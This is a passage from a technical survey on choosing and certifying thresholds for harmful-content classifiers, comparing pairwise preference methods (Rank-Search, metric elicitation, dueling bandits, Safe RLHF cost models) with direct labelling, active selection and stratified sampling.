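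Xu and colleagues also prove lower bounds. Even with a perfect ranking, a binary search must use direct labels to classify on the order of log K items. Even if the two items on either side of the boundary are known, classifying the rest by comparison alone takes a number of comparisons proportional to a sum of 1/gap² like the one in the upper bound. Rank-Search therefore comes close to the best possible growth rates. The multiplier in the lower bound is at most 0.1, compared with 32 in the upper bound, so the bounds give little indication of how many comparisons an operator would have to buy.

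In simulations with 50 to 500 items, each repeated 500 times, Rank-Search used far fewer direct labels than two methods that use only direct labels. The difference nearly disappeared when the items were spread evenly from those no rater would call positive to those every rater would.

Rank-Search's lead also shrank on more realistic data, though it still used fewer direct labels. The researchers took up to 491 reading passages with difficulty levels from 1 to 12 and had the algorithm pick out those at level 7 or above. They converted each level into a chance by dividing it by 13 and generated the comparisons from a model fitted to real ones, so no rater answered the algorithm's questions. The lead probably shrank because many passages were at levels 6 and 7, whose chances of 6/13 and 7/13 are only 0.04 from one half. By Hoeffding's inequality, classifying one such passage takes about 3,300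 ratings instead of 85, and comparisons can't replace those ratings.

Borderline messages create the same problem in moderation. Rank-Search saves the most when nearly every message is obviously harmful or harmless, but direct labels are also most reliable for those messages. In the running example, raters make no mistakes, so one direct label per message is enough and the algorithm saves nothing.

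### Comparing two machine verdicts on one item

People can also compare two verdicts on a single item. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with content moderation. Two models each give a post a risk score, and a moderator can either take a quick look and say which score seems closer to the truth, or investigate fully and establish the true value. The operator must decide how to divide a fixed budget between quick comparisons and full investigations.

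The authors set the price of a preference at 1 and the price of a true label at ρ, which is greater than 1. With *B* to spend, the operator faces the constraint

ρ × (number of labels) + (number of preferences) ≤ B

If a label costs 10 and a preference costs 1, an operator with a budget of 1,000 could buy 100 labels, or 60 labels and 400 preferences. A label also provides the preference at no extra cost, because anyone who knows the true value can work out which score was closer.

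Preference-Calibrated Active Learning starts with a batch of fully labelled items. It uses these to estimate how much a label or a preference would reduce the uncertainty of the final result for different kinds of item. It then gives every other item a probability of receiving a label, a preference or neither, chosen to minimise the variance of the result within the budget. Finally, it combines all three groups of items and weights the labelled ones to correct for their unequal chances of selection.

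Dong and colleagues prove that the variance grows without limit as the share of labelled items approaches zero, if labels contain information that preferences lack. Suppose, for example, that the two models score a post at 0.2 and 0.4. A moderator will prefer 0.4 whether the true risk is 0.5 or 0.9, so no number of preferences can show whether both scores are far too low.

Preferences are still worth buying if they are cheap enough for what they tell. In the version of the method that picks items at random, the best mix includes preferences whenever

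ρ > (information added by a label) / (information added by a preference)

The information added by a preference or a label is measured relative to what the machine scores already provide. If a preference adds a quarter as much information as a label, it is worth including preferences once a label costs more than four times as much as a preference. The operator needs labelled data to estimate that fraction.

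The test on real data used 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness to estimate how politeness relates to hedging phrases such as "I think". When a label was assumed to cost 20 to 200 times as much as a preference, the method gave narrower confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on labels, and the intervals covered the true value about as often as they should.

In this test, Dong and colleagues computed each preference by checking which of two models' scores was closer to the human rating, so no person compared the scores. The preferences therefore contained no errors, and the price ratios were not based on measured working times. The budget also excluded the 1,000 fully labelled requests that the method used for planning.

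The method also estimates an average or a similar property of the whole population, and does not choose a threshold. It could in principle estimate the miss rate at a threshold the operator has already picked, but the result would be a confidence interval that is accurate for large samples, which is weaker than a certificate.

### Anchoring a harm score at zero

Developers who train a harm score on comparisons need a way to fix its zero point. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Safe RLHF*, a method for training chatbots to be both helpful and harmless. Crowdworkers first labelled each response safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and unsafe otherwise. They then ranked responses to the same prompt by harmlessness. The researchers trained a "cost model" on both kinds of judgement to give each response a score *C* that rises with harm.

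For a pair in which people judged response *w* more harmful than response *l*, the training loss is

−log σ(C(w) − C(l)) − log σ(s_w × C(w)) − log σ(s_l × C(l))

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, and *s* is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss and depends only on the difference between the scores. The other two terms treat each direct label as a comparison with an imaginary response that lies exactly on the boundary and has a score of 0. A harmful response should "win" against it, and a harmless one should lose.

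Suppose the harmful response in a pair scores 1.5 and the harmless one scores −1. The model then assigns a probability of 92% to the human ranking, 82% to the harmful label and 73% to the harmless label. Adding 3 to both scores leaves the ranking at 92%, but the harmless response now scores 2 and the probability of its label falls from 73% to 12%. The label terms therefore push the scores back down, which the comparison term alone does not do.

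In the first round of training, the cost model matched the human ranking on 74% of test pairs and the safety label on 96% of test responses. For a later model trained on data from all three rounds, the figures were 70% and 86%. The comparisons did help to train the chatbot, whose harmlessness improved much less when Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model with the output of an ordinary safety classifier. This result doesn't show whether comparisons also help to set a threshold.

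A score of 0 is also a poor default threshold for deployment. It corresponds to an even chance of a harmful label in the training data, and 53% of the original chatbot's responses to the evaluation prompts were harmful. Suppose the training data were half harmful and the score were perfectly calibrated to them. In otherwise similar traffic that is 1% harmful, a response scoring 0 would be harmful only about 1% of the time. The operator still needs labels from real traffic to find the right threshold.

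For *k* responses to a prompt, there are k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only *k* labels, so six responses give 15 comparisons and 6 labels. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the comparisons therefore outweigh the labels and can make the model score a harmless response as unsafe merely because it is slightly worse than another harmless one. The paper lists examples of content labelled safe that scored 0.70 and 0.80.

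The examples show real errors, but the explanation is doubtful. Scores of −3 and −1 satisfy a comparison just as well as scores of 1 and 3, so comparing two harmless responses does not in itself push either score above zero. The published loss also includes the labels of both responses in every pair. Six responses therefore contribute 15 comparison terms and 30 label terms, although the label terms repeat only six human judgements.

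### The heavy-tail objection

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) raises a different objection, that Bradley–Terry models underestimate average safety costs. In many tasks, most attempts do little harm and a few do a great deal, because one accident leads to others. A comparison shows that a disaster was worse than a minor mishap, but gives little information about how much worse. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 5 between two hidden scores gives the worse item a 99.3% chance of being picked as worse, and a difference of 10 raises that only to 99.995%. The learned costs therefore tend to be spread too evenly, and their average is too low.

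Li and colleagues tested this mainly on simulated robots and vehicles that had to keep their average cost below a limit. In three navigation tasks with limits of 20, 35 and 40, agents trained with a standard Bradley–Terry cost model, which also used safety labels, had true costs of 27.0, 41.9 and 50.8. The proposed remedy requires unsafe attempts to score above a positive margin instead of just above zero. Combined with other training changes, it lowered the costs to 18.5, 34.9 and 37.5. Agents that could see the true costs went slightly over the limit in two of these tasks.

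The evidence for language models is thin. Li and colleagues describe their experiment with a small Llama model as preliminary. With another language model as judge, the new method had a harmlessness win rate of 82%, compared with 77% for the method of Dai and colleagues. Average learned costs were almost the same, at −3.03 and −2.97. The new method also assumes that people's answers contain no errors.

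This objection matters less for the operator in the running example, because a miss rate counts an allowed message with bomb instructions the same as an allowed insult. Underestimating the worst harms would matter to an operator who wanted to limit total harm, weighted by severity. That operator would need direct ratings of severity, because comparisons barely distinguish bad harms from catastrophic ones. Even the remedy of Li and colleagues relies on direct labels, because it adjusts its margin during training until the predicted share of unsafe attempts matches the share that people labelled unsafe.

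## Theory and simulation: comparing candidate thresholds, and dueling bandits

Comparing operating points directly addresses where blocking should begin, which comparing items cannot show. If a person weighs missed harm against wrongful blocking in a stable way, 5 to 20 answers are enough to find their preferred threshold. Finding a favourite can take hundreds or thousands of answers when the candidates have no natural order or people disagree.

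### Why preference has a single peak

An operator who has calibrated probabilities and knows the losses from false alarms and misses doesn't need comparisons to set the threshold. Under the rule given earlier, the threshold is the loss from a false alarm divided by the combined loss from a false alarm and a miss. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should block when the chance of harm is at least 1 in 21, or about 4.8%.

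Suppose the operator raises the threshold slightly and so lets through 1,000 messages that the system used to block. With a false alarm costing 1 and a miss costing 20, the effect depends on how many of those messages are harmful:

| Chance of harm among the 1,000 | Added cost of misses | Saved cost of false alarms | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 400 | 980 | saves 580 |
| 4.8% | 952 | 952 | none |
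| 10% | 2,000 | 900 | costs 1,100 |

Total cost therefore falls until the threshold reaches 4.8%, then rises. A person who weighs errors this way likes each higher threshold better up to that single best one, and less after it.

Hiranandani and colleagues prove this geometrically. They plot the outcomes that any classifier could achieve with the available information, with correctly blocked harmful items on one axis and correctly allowed harmless items on the other. The points form a convex region, and those produced by thresholds on the true probability of harm lie along its upper edge. Fixed weights on the two kinds of error define a direction on this plot, and the edge has only one furthest point in any given direction. The proof assumes that no large group of items shares the same probability.

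For a single peak, it is enough that a higher score always means a higher chance of harm. The scores don't need to be calibrated, because people compare the error counts and never see the scores. But if messages scoring 0.6 are harmful less often than messages scoring 0.5, there may be two peaks, and a search can settle on the lower one. Small samples can also create extra peaks by chance.

### Searching for the peak

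Hiranandani and colleagues call their method metric elicitation. It finds the peak by binary search:

1. Start with all thresholds from 0 to 1 and mark the points 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.
2. Ask the person to compare each neighbouring pair, which makes four questions.
3. Keep the half of the range that contains the peak. If the person prefers 0.25 to 0.5, keep 0 to 0.5. If they prefer 0.5 to both of its neighbours, keep 0.25 to 0.75. If they prefer 0.75 to 0.5, keep 0.5 to 1.
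4. Divide the remaining range into quarters and repeat until it is narrower than the tolerance.

With a tolerance of 0.05, the range shrinks to 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and then 0.031, so the search takes five rounds and 20 questions. The answer about the highest pair never affects which half the search keeps, so 15 questions give the same result. If the person is perfectly consistent, the question about the lowest pair is also unnecessary, and one or two questions per round are enough, for a total of 5 to 10. Any further questions only reveal inconsistent answers.

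Halving the tolerance adds one round, so the number of questions grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the tolerance. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this growth rate. A single answer can at best halve the possibilities, so telling apart 20 positions takes at least five answers.

A tolerance of 0.05 is coarse when misses are much worse than false alarms. A search that ends with the range 0.016 to 0.047 shows only that the person considers a miss between 20 and 63 times as bad as a false alarm. Reducing the tolerance to 0.005 takes three more rounds, for a total of 24 questions at three per round.

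### Wrong answers and uncertain counts

The guarantees allow for one kind of mistake. Hiranandani and colleagues assume that a person may answer wrongly when the two options differ in value by less than some amount, ε_Ω, but always answers correctly otherwise. The error in the estimated weights is then at most

√2 × ε + constant × √ε_Ω

The square root appears because total cost changes slowly near its lowest point, so thresholds some distance apart can be almost equally good. To halve this part of the error, the person would have to notice differences a quarter as large. For the same reason, a slightly wrong threshold raises total cost only a little.

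People also make careless mistakes on easy questions, but this model assumes they don't. If someone had a 5% chance of answering each of 15 questions wrongly, 54% of sessions would contain at least one wrong answer. Some of these errors would be harmless, but an error in the first round can discard the half of the range that contains the right threshold, and the search never returns to it. Asking every question three times and taking the majority answer would reduce the 54% to about 10% if the repeated answers were independent, though answers from the same person probably wouldn't be.

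The displayed counts are also uncertain. In the earlier example, Setting B stops 5 more of every 100 harmful messages than Setting A. If the operator has labelled 59 harmful messages, only about three of them will score between the two thresholds. That number could easily be one or five by chance, and the screen would then show a difference of 2 or 8 instead of 5.

Getting better counts takes far longer than making the comparisons. Knowing every threshold's miss rate to within 5 percentage points would take 73,800 random labels, or 615 hours at half a minute each. Twenty operating-point comparisons would take less than two hours, even at five minutes each.

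### A study with ten people

In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) give a full account of the ten-person study from the first section. They call the study the first implementation of metric elicitation. The participants were 25 to 28 years old and highly educated, and none reported more than some knowledge of healthcare.

The researchers trained a simple classifier on half of a 699-case breast cancer dataset and calculated error counts for many thresholds on the other half. In video sessions, participants saw two sets of counts side by side, as flow charts and bar charts scaled to 100 patients, and clicked on the one they preferred. The search used a tolerance of 0.05. The program then moved on to the 15 random test pairs without announcing the change.

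The cost ratios below follow from the estimated thresholds:

| Estimated threshold | Participants | A miss is this many times as bad | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 2 | 31 | 87%, 100% |
| 0.125 | 3 | 7 | 87%, 93%, 93% |
| 0.141 | 3 | 6 | 87%, 100%, 100% |
| 0.328 | 1 | 2.0 | 73% |
| 0.359 | 1 | 1.8 | 87% |

The average prediction rate was 91%, but Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline. Many random pairs are easy, because almost anyone who considers a missed cancer worse than a false alarm would choose the same option. One standard trade-off applied to all ten people might have predicted their choices nearly as well.

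The interviews give better support for asking people to compare. Every participant said that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They found it easier to compare two sets of counts. They also wanted to see the share of cancers each system caught and a description of what each error would mean for patients.

A safety operator would need to change the display to show counts per 10,000 messages or more, because at a 1% base rate a chart scaled to 100 messages would contain only one harmful message. The study's participants also judged an imagined medical system in which they had no stake, and none repeated the session to test whether their answers were stable.

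Later work broadens the range of questions people can be asked. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (2025) adds costs and rewards specific to each classifier, which would let an operator weigh, for example, the expense of running a larger model against fewer errors. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) develops a similar procedure for classifiers that can return more than one label. In moderation, such a classifier might return both "harmful" and "harmless" for an ambiguous message, which could then go to a human reviewer.

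### Options without an order

Binary search requires candidates that can be put in a single order. An operator may instead be choosing among several classifiers, or among combinations of separate thresholds for violence, fraud and self-harm. Dueling bandit methods are designed for such choices. Each option is called an arm, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine.

Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, describe the basic model. Each pair of options has a fixed but unknown chance that one will win a comparison, and every answer is an independent draw with that chance. These chances form a preference matrix. In the following invented example, each cell gives the chance that people prefer the row's setting to the column's:

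| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.60 | – | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.35 | – | 0.60 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | – |

Setting B is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other option more than half the time. A Condorcet winner may not exist, for example if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Many methods then look for a Copeland winner, an option that beats as many others as possible.

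Researchers judge these algorithms by two measures, regret and identification. Regret adds up, over all comparisons, the average amount by which the two displayed options fall short of the best one. Comparing C with D in the table adds (0.15 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.225, while comparing B with itself adds nothing. Regret suits a search engine, because its users are affected by the quality of every result it shows them. Identification measures how many comparisons the algorithm makes before it identifies the best option with a stated confidence. It suits an operator who pays judges by the question, because a judge who compares B with itself must still be paid but provides no information.

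### Double Thompson Sampling

Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, designed a widely studied algorithm for keeping regret low. It chooses each new question as follows:

1. For every pair, calculate the observed win rate and a margin of error, √(α log t / n). Here *n* is the number of times people have compared the pair, *t* is the number of questions so far and α controls how cautious the algorithm is.
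2. Count how many rivals each option could still beat if its true win rates were at the top of their margins. Keep only the options with the highest count.
3. For every pair, draw a random but plausible win rate from a beta distribution, which reflects the answers so far. If A has beaten B three times and lost twice, the draws average 4/7 but vary widely. After 300 wins and 200 losses they would all be close to 0.6.
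4. Among the options kept in step 2, choose the one that beats the most rivals according to these draws.
5. Draw new win rates for every option against the chosen one. Rule out any option that has almost certainly beaten it already, and pick the one with the highest draw as its opponent. The chosen option can also face itself, with a win rate of exactly one half.
6. Ask a person to compare the two, record the answer and start again.

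The random draws make the algorithm try options that have few answers, because their plausible win rates vary most. As evidence builds, it shows strong options more often. It has no rule for stopping and declaring a winner with 95% confidence, because it was built for a different purpose.

Wu and Liu prove an upper bound on regret. For each pair of options, the bound includes a term proportional to log *T* / gap², where *T* is the number of questions and the gap is the distance between the pair's win rate and one half. With *K* options, total regret grows at most in proportion to *K*² log *T*, and more slowly in most practical cases. The proof assumes no exact ties.

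### How many comparisons it takes to find a winner

The number of answers needed to identify the better of two settings also grows with the inverse square of the gap. If people prefer one setting 75% of the time, 24 answers are enough to make the majority right with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. It takes 600 answers at 55% and about 15,000 at 51%, and no number is enough if people are evenly split.

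Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, studied how many comparisons are needed when all that is known is that a Condorcet winner exists. Earlier work by other researchers had achieved a total of about

log(1/δ) × Σ 1/gap²

where δ is the permitted chance of error and the sum covers the winner's gap against each of the other options. This is expensive when the winner only narrowly beats its rivals.

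Saad and colleagues point out that we can also prove an option is the winner by showing that every other option loses to at least one option. Suppose the winner beats each of ten rivals 52 to 48, but each rival loses 80 to 20 to one of the others. With δ = 5%, the old formula gives about 75,000 comparisons, while finding and confirming one 80 to 20 loss for each rival takes about 1,900. Both figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, which can be large.

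Saad and colleagues' algorithm starts with a guess at the required budget. In each round it looks for a strong opponent for every remaining option, scores the options, and drops the lowest-scoring eighth. If it can't certify the last remaining option, it doubles the budget and starts again. They prove that the resulting growth rate is close to the best possible.

This helps less with candidate thresholds than the example suggests. If one person has stable costs and makes more mistakes on closer comparisons, the best threshold is the one most likely to beat each of the others. The old formula can then be improved only by constants and logarithmic factors.

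Saad and colleagues restate a lower bound on the number of comparisons any algorithm needs to find the best setting. If the best of ten settings beats each rival 75% of the time, and no rival loses more often to any other setting, an algorithm that is right 95% of the time on every such problem needs at least 58 comparisons on average. The minimum rises to 362 if the best setting wins 60% of the time, and to about 1,450 if it wins 55%.

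Adding more candidate thresholds makes the gaps smaller. Near the peak, halving the distance between neighbouring thresholds divides their difference in cost by about four. If the gap shrinks in proportion, finding the better neighbour takes about 16 times as many answers. There is little reason to collect that many answers, because the two thresholds are almost equally good. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe a more sensible goal, accepting any option whose gap from the best is below a chosen limit.

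Saad and colleagues ran simulations on artificial preference matrices with up to 900 options. Their algorithm needed fewer comparisons than one older method with 64 options, and the number it needed grew much more slowly than another method's as options were added. However, they multiplied each method's stopping rule by a fixed factor to offset overcautious constants, so the results don't show how many comparisons the guarantees would require.

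### Simulations with human judges in mind

Yan, Craswell and colleagues (2022), in *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits*, asked whether these algorithms could find the best of many passages answering a search query, using comparisons made by paid human judges. They required that the number of comparisons grow roughly in proportion to the number of items, that the algorithm still work when items are nearly tied, and that no pair need many independent judges.

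They simulated 100 items with a budget of 1,000 comparisons. In Case A, the items had a strict order and the better one always won 75% of the time. In Case B, two equally good items each beat the other 98 items 75% of the time, and those 98 were all tied. The researchers ran each algorithm 1,000 times on each case:

| Algorithm | Case A: found the best item | Case B: found at least one of the best two | Most judges needed for one pair, Case A |
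|---|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson Sampling | 12.4% | 71.7% | 4–24 |
| MergeDTS | 10.8% | 63.9% | 31–93 |
| Round-Efficient Dueling Bandits | 14.1% | 76.9% | 2–5 |
| Pruning | 50.2% | 76.0% | 2–5 |
| Pruning with a repeated final | 51.0% | 81.4% | 3–6 |

MergeDTS is a variant of Double Thompson Sampling that begins by comparing items within small groups. The Round-Efficient algorithm pairs off the items as in a tournament and drops those that fall clearly behind. The pruning method, which Clarke and colleagues developed earlier, has less theory behind it. It compares each item with at least seven random others, discards those that lose most of their comparisons, and repeats until nine or fewer are left, then compares every remaining pair. The pruning method took only about 600 to 780 comparisons, even with the final round repeated.

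Yan and colleagues concluded that the pruning method was the only suitable one. Some of the other algorithms repeatedly compare the same close pair, and every repeat requires a new judge. Others aim to collect data on all pairs, but 100 items form 4,950 pairs, so a budget of 1,000 comparisons can't cover every pair even once. Many of the theoretical guarantees also exclude ties, which are common when people compare similar items.

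The test left little room for inefficiency with 1,000 comparisons, because by the lower bound above, any algorithm with 95% confidence would need at least about 640 on average in Case A. An operator comparing ten settings has only 45 pairs to consider, and Yan and colleagues themselves say that Double Thompson Sampling may be practical for small sets.

They then used the pruning method to collect 10,697 usable judgements from crowdworkers, for just under 36 cents each. When they repeated the final stage with new judges, the two groups of judges agreed on at least one best passage for only 22 of 50 queries. The passages in that stage had survived several rounds of pruning, so many were probably nearly tied. At the same price per judgement, the minimum of 1,450 comparisons for ten settings with 55% preferences would cost about $520.

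### A preferred setting without a certificate

A dueling bandit is a reasonable choice when there are a few distinct options, no order that a binary search could use, and reliable error counts for each option. It is a poor way to measure how much better one option is than another. Busa-Fekete and colleagues warn that observed win rates may be biased, because the number of comparisons for each pair depends on earlier answers.

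In *Statistical Consequences of Dueling Bandits*, Saxena, Chen and Liu (2021) compared Double Thompson Sampling with random selection of pairs in simulations of three or five options, running each set-up 5,000 times. Double Thompson Sampling showed the best option to almost every simulated participant and had much lower regret. But it concentrates on likely winners and collects few answers about the other options, and it needed more participants to detect real differences between pairs. It also produced more false findings of a difference when all the options were equally good.

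Correctly identifying the threshold people prefer does not guarantee that its error rates are acceptable. If every candidate misses at least 7% of harmful messages, people will still prefer one of them, but the operator in the running example will fail to meet the 5% target.

The operator can combine the two kinds of evidence by first using Learn Then Test to certify a set of thresholds from direct labels, then asking people to choose among them. In the earlier example with 200 harmful messages, they would choose among 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If people compared thresholds before the labels were collected, the operator would have to guess the counts they are supposed to judge.

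### Whose preferences count

Ali and colleagues estimated thresholds from 0.031 to 0.359 for their ten participants. Measurement error may explain some of the spread, since the trade-off estimated for the participant at 0.328 predicted only 73% of later choices. Still, someone who considers a miss 31 times as bad as a false alarm wants a very different system from someone who considers it twice as bad.

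The average threshold depends on whether we average the thresholds or the cost ratios. The mean of the ten thresholds is 0.155, while the mean of the ten cost ratios is 10.5, which implies a threshold of 0.087. The two participants with the most extreme ratios have much more influence on the second figure. The median threshold is about 0.13 either way.

By the median voter theorem, no alternative can defeat the median in a majority vote when everyone's preference has a single peak. Anyone whose ideal threshold is at or below the median prefers the median to any higher threshold, and these people are at least half of the group. The same argument applies in reverse to lower thresholds. A dueling bandit that puts each question to a randomly chosen person would therefore tend towards the median.

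A majority vote doesn't measure how strongly people feel or who suffers from the errors. A preference rate of 55% could come from one undecided person, or from a population in which 55% always choose A and 45% always choose B. Yan and colleagues treat differences of opinion as noise, along with mistakes. This is reasonable for finding a good search result, but it hides a conflict when 45% of people object to how often a system blocks them. An operator who records which person gave each answer can at least tell the two cases apart.

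The choice of judges also matters. Hiranandani and colleagues give the example of a doctor who knows the consequences of both kinds of error, and mention website experiments in which all users collectively act as the judge. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* suggests ethicists or other relevant decision-makers for questions of fairness between groups. Paid raters are the easiest people for a moderation team to ask, but they don't bear the harm or have their own messages blocked.

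The thesis also extends the method to error rates for separate groups, so that judges can object to a system that protects most people at the expense of a few. This requires more questions and more labels. To certify a 5% miss rate for each of five groups, the operator would need 59 harmful examples from every group, or 295 in all. If 1% of traffic is harmful, finding them would take at least 29,500 random labels on average.

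## Theory: choosing which items to label

In the running example, 99 of every 100 labels on randomly chosen messages go to harmless ones. An operator who already has the classifier's scores can use them to choose more informative messages, a practice called active selection. Active selection requires far fewer labels than random selection for a local target, which depends on messages with similar scores, but only slightly fewer for a tail target.

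### Searching along the score

Ordinary binary search over the classifier's scores needs only a few labels, but one wrong label can lead it to the wrong threshold, and raters disagree near a real boundary.

Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, solve a version of the problem in which the chance of a "harmful" answer rises along the ordering and items near the boundary are the hardest. Suppose that 60% of answers are "harmful" just above the boundary and 40% just below it. Their method then works roughly as follows:

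1. Sort the items by score and give every position the same weight as a possible location of the boundary.
2. Ask a rater about the item at the median of the weights.
3. If the answer is "harmful", the boundary probably lies lower, so multiply the weights below the item by 1.2 and those above it by 0.8. If the answer is "harmless", do the reverse.
4. Repeat until most of the budget is gone. Then pick a few positions spread across those the search visited, and test them with further questions.

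The number of questions needed is about log₂ *n* / *C*, where *n* is the number of items and *C* is the information in one answer, measured in bits. For 60/40 answers, *C* is 0.029, so 1,000 items take about 343 questions, and doubling the number of items adds only 34. The formula leaves out smaller terms that depend on the required confidence and may not be negligible at 1,000 items. In simulations with a billion items, the method used 2.3 times fewer questions than a binary search that repeats each question.

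Deciding whether one borderline item is harmful takes many ratings by comparison. If 60% of raters would call it harmful, the observed share must be within 0.1 of that figure to guarantee the correct majority. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 185 ratings keep the chance of a larger error to 5%. This bound is conservative, and an exact binomial calculation gives roughly 65 to 70 ratings. The search can locate a boundary among 1,000 items with fewer than the roughly 370 ratings that the Hoeffding bound gives for two borderline items, because it accepts any position close enough to the boundary.

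In the running example, where raters make no mistakes, the operator can divide the scores into 1,000 narrow bands and search for the band where a message has the desired chance of being harmful. At each step, the operator chooses a band and labels a new message from it. For a 1-in-11 chance of harm, the formula gives roughly 1,250 labels to find a band where the chance is between 6% and 12%.

An operator who already knows roughly which classifier scores are relevant needs even fewer labels, because they can label only items with those scores. About 350 labels are enough to estimate a harm rate near 9% to within 3 percentage points. If the relevant scores make up 1% of traffic, an operator sampling at random would have to label about 35,000 items to get 350 with those scores.

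### Why the tail target saves less

Suppose that the top 5% of traffic by score holds 90% of the harmful messages. For 10,000 messages, the figures are:

| | Messages | Harmful | Labels per harmful message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% by score | 500 | 90 | 5.6 |
| Remaining 95% | 9,500 | 10 | 950 |

In the top band, 18% of messages are harmful, so an operator could collect 59 harmful examples with about 330 labels. But the operator can't use these examples to certify a 5% miss rate, because blocking the whole top band would still miss 10 of the 100 harmful messages. The threshold has to be low enough to include some of the remaining traffic, where only one message in 950 is harmful.

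The top band helps a little. If the operator knew that the remaining traffic held exactly 10% of the harm, the classifier could miss up to half of that harm and stay within a 5% miss rate. By the order-statistic rule, a threshold at the lowest score among five harmful messages from that traffic would exceed this limit (1/2)^5, or 3%, of the time. Finding five takes 4,750 labels on average, 19% fewer than the 5,900 for random labelling. The average true miss rate is 1.7% with either method.

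In practice the operator has to estimate the 10% figure from the same few harmful messages. Five harmful messages in 4,750 labels are compatible with a true rate between about a third and twice the observed rate. If the remaining traffic held 20% of the harm, a threshold that missed half of that harm would have an overall miss rate of 10%.

A classifier that also ranks the remaining traffic well narrows the search, but raters still have to check the lowest-scoring messages. Suppose the next 15% of traffic holds seven of the ten remaining harmful messages and the bottom 80% holds three. The right threshold is then in the middle band, where raters find about one harmful message per 214 labels. An operator who labels only that band assumes that the bottom 80% contains very little harm. To certify with 95% confidence that the bottom 80% holds no more than 5% of all harm, raters would have to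 label about 4,800 messages from it and find none harmful.

### Keeping the estimates unbiased

An operator can't simply add up labels from different bands. Suppose an operator has a million logged messages with the proportions above and labels 500 of the 50,000 in the top band and 4,750 of the 950,000 below it. Raters find 90 harmful messages in the top-band sample and 5 in the other. If the system blocks exactly the top band, the miss rate calculated from the raw counts is 5 in 95, or 5.3%.

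Stratified sampling corrects this by scaling each band back to its true size. Each label in the top band represents 100 messages, and each label below it represents 200. The estimate is therefore 9,000 harmful messages above the threshold and 1,000 below it, which gives the correct miss rate of 10%. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses a similar design for systems whose risk changes over time. It chooses items to label by sampling uniformly from a recent window of traffic, or within each slice when an operator wants a separate guarantee for each one.

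Inverse-probability weighting allows each message to have a different chance of being selected for labelling. A labelled message that had a chance π of selection counts as 1/π messages. The estimated total is right on average, however uneven the chances, as long as none of them is zero and the operator records each one.

The estimate is erratic when each message has only a small chance of being labeled. If raters label one in 10,000 messages from the remaining traffic, they read 95 and have a 90% chance of finding no harm, which would make the estimated miss rate 0%. If they find one harmful message, it counts as 10,000, more than all the harmful messages in the top band, and the estimated miss rate jumps to 53%. The estimated amount of harm in the remaining traffic is correct on average over many samples, but a single sample gives almost no useful information about it.

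Kang, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies*, looked for better probabilities for choosing which items to label. Their system, SUPG, uses a fixed number of labels to set a score threshold that must capture a stated share of the positive items, such as video frames that contain a hummingbird. They prove that, with calibrated scores, selecting items with probability proportional to the square root of the score gives the best estimate of the total number of positives. Selecting in proportion to the score itself is usually no better than uniform random sampling, because it selects too few low-scoring items.

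The calculations below apply these rules to the two bands. The last two columns give the number of labels needed for the same precision, relative to random sampling, and the miss rate is that of a system that blocks the top band:

| Selection rule | Labels in top band | Total harm | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Proportional to harm rate | 90% | 1.00 | 8.5 |
| Proportional to its square root | 41% | 0.25 | 1.45 |
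| Best for the miss rate | 6% | 0.68 | 0.98 |

The square-root rule needs only a quarter as many labels as random sampling to estimate total harm, but 45% more to estimate the miss rate, because it moves labels away from the traffic that contains the misses. Even the best possible split between the two bands reduces the number of labels needed to estimate the miss rate by only about 2% compared with random sampling.

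Published gains for recall targets can be much larger (recall is one minus the miss rate). Kang and colleagues report improvements of up to 30 times in the quality of the results, and *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025) reports up to 20 times better precision at a fixed recall target. The method's theoretical advantage is greatest when scores are reliable and close to 0 or 1. A classifier that leaves 10% of the harm in low-scoring traffic doesn't meet that condition. To guard against poor scores, SUPG draws 10% of its labeled sample uniformly at random, so each message's weight is at most ten times what it would be if the whole sample were drawn that way.

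SUPG's guarantee also relies on a normal approximation that becomes exact only as the sample grows. Kang and colleagues found it adequate for samples of more than 100, but 100 random messages in the running example contain only one that is harmful. In *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025), Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran found cases where SUPG missed its target more than 75% of the time, when the permitted failure rate was 10%. Their own method, BARGAIN, has a guarantee that holds for finite samples. It improved recall over SUPG by up to 118% when the target was precision, but precision by only up to 19% when the target was recall.

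Zeighami and colleagues also prove that when a dataset contains few positives, no method can both guarantee a recall target and keep precision high. They therefore offer a weaker guarantee as an option for recall targets. Their experiments used an expensive language model to supply the correct labels, so they don't show how well the methods work when human labelers make mistakes.

### Certificates that survive continuous checking

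The order-statistic rule and Learn Then Test allow only one check, at a sample size fixed in advance. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) shows that if labelling and checking continue indefinitely, a threshold that uses the safety margin for one fixed sample size will, under mild conditions, exceed its error target infinitely often.

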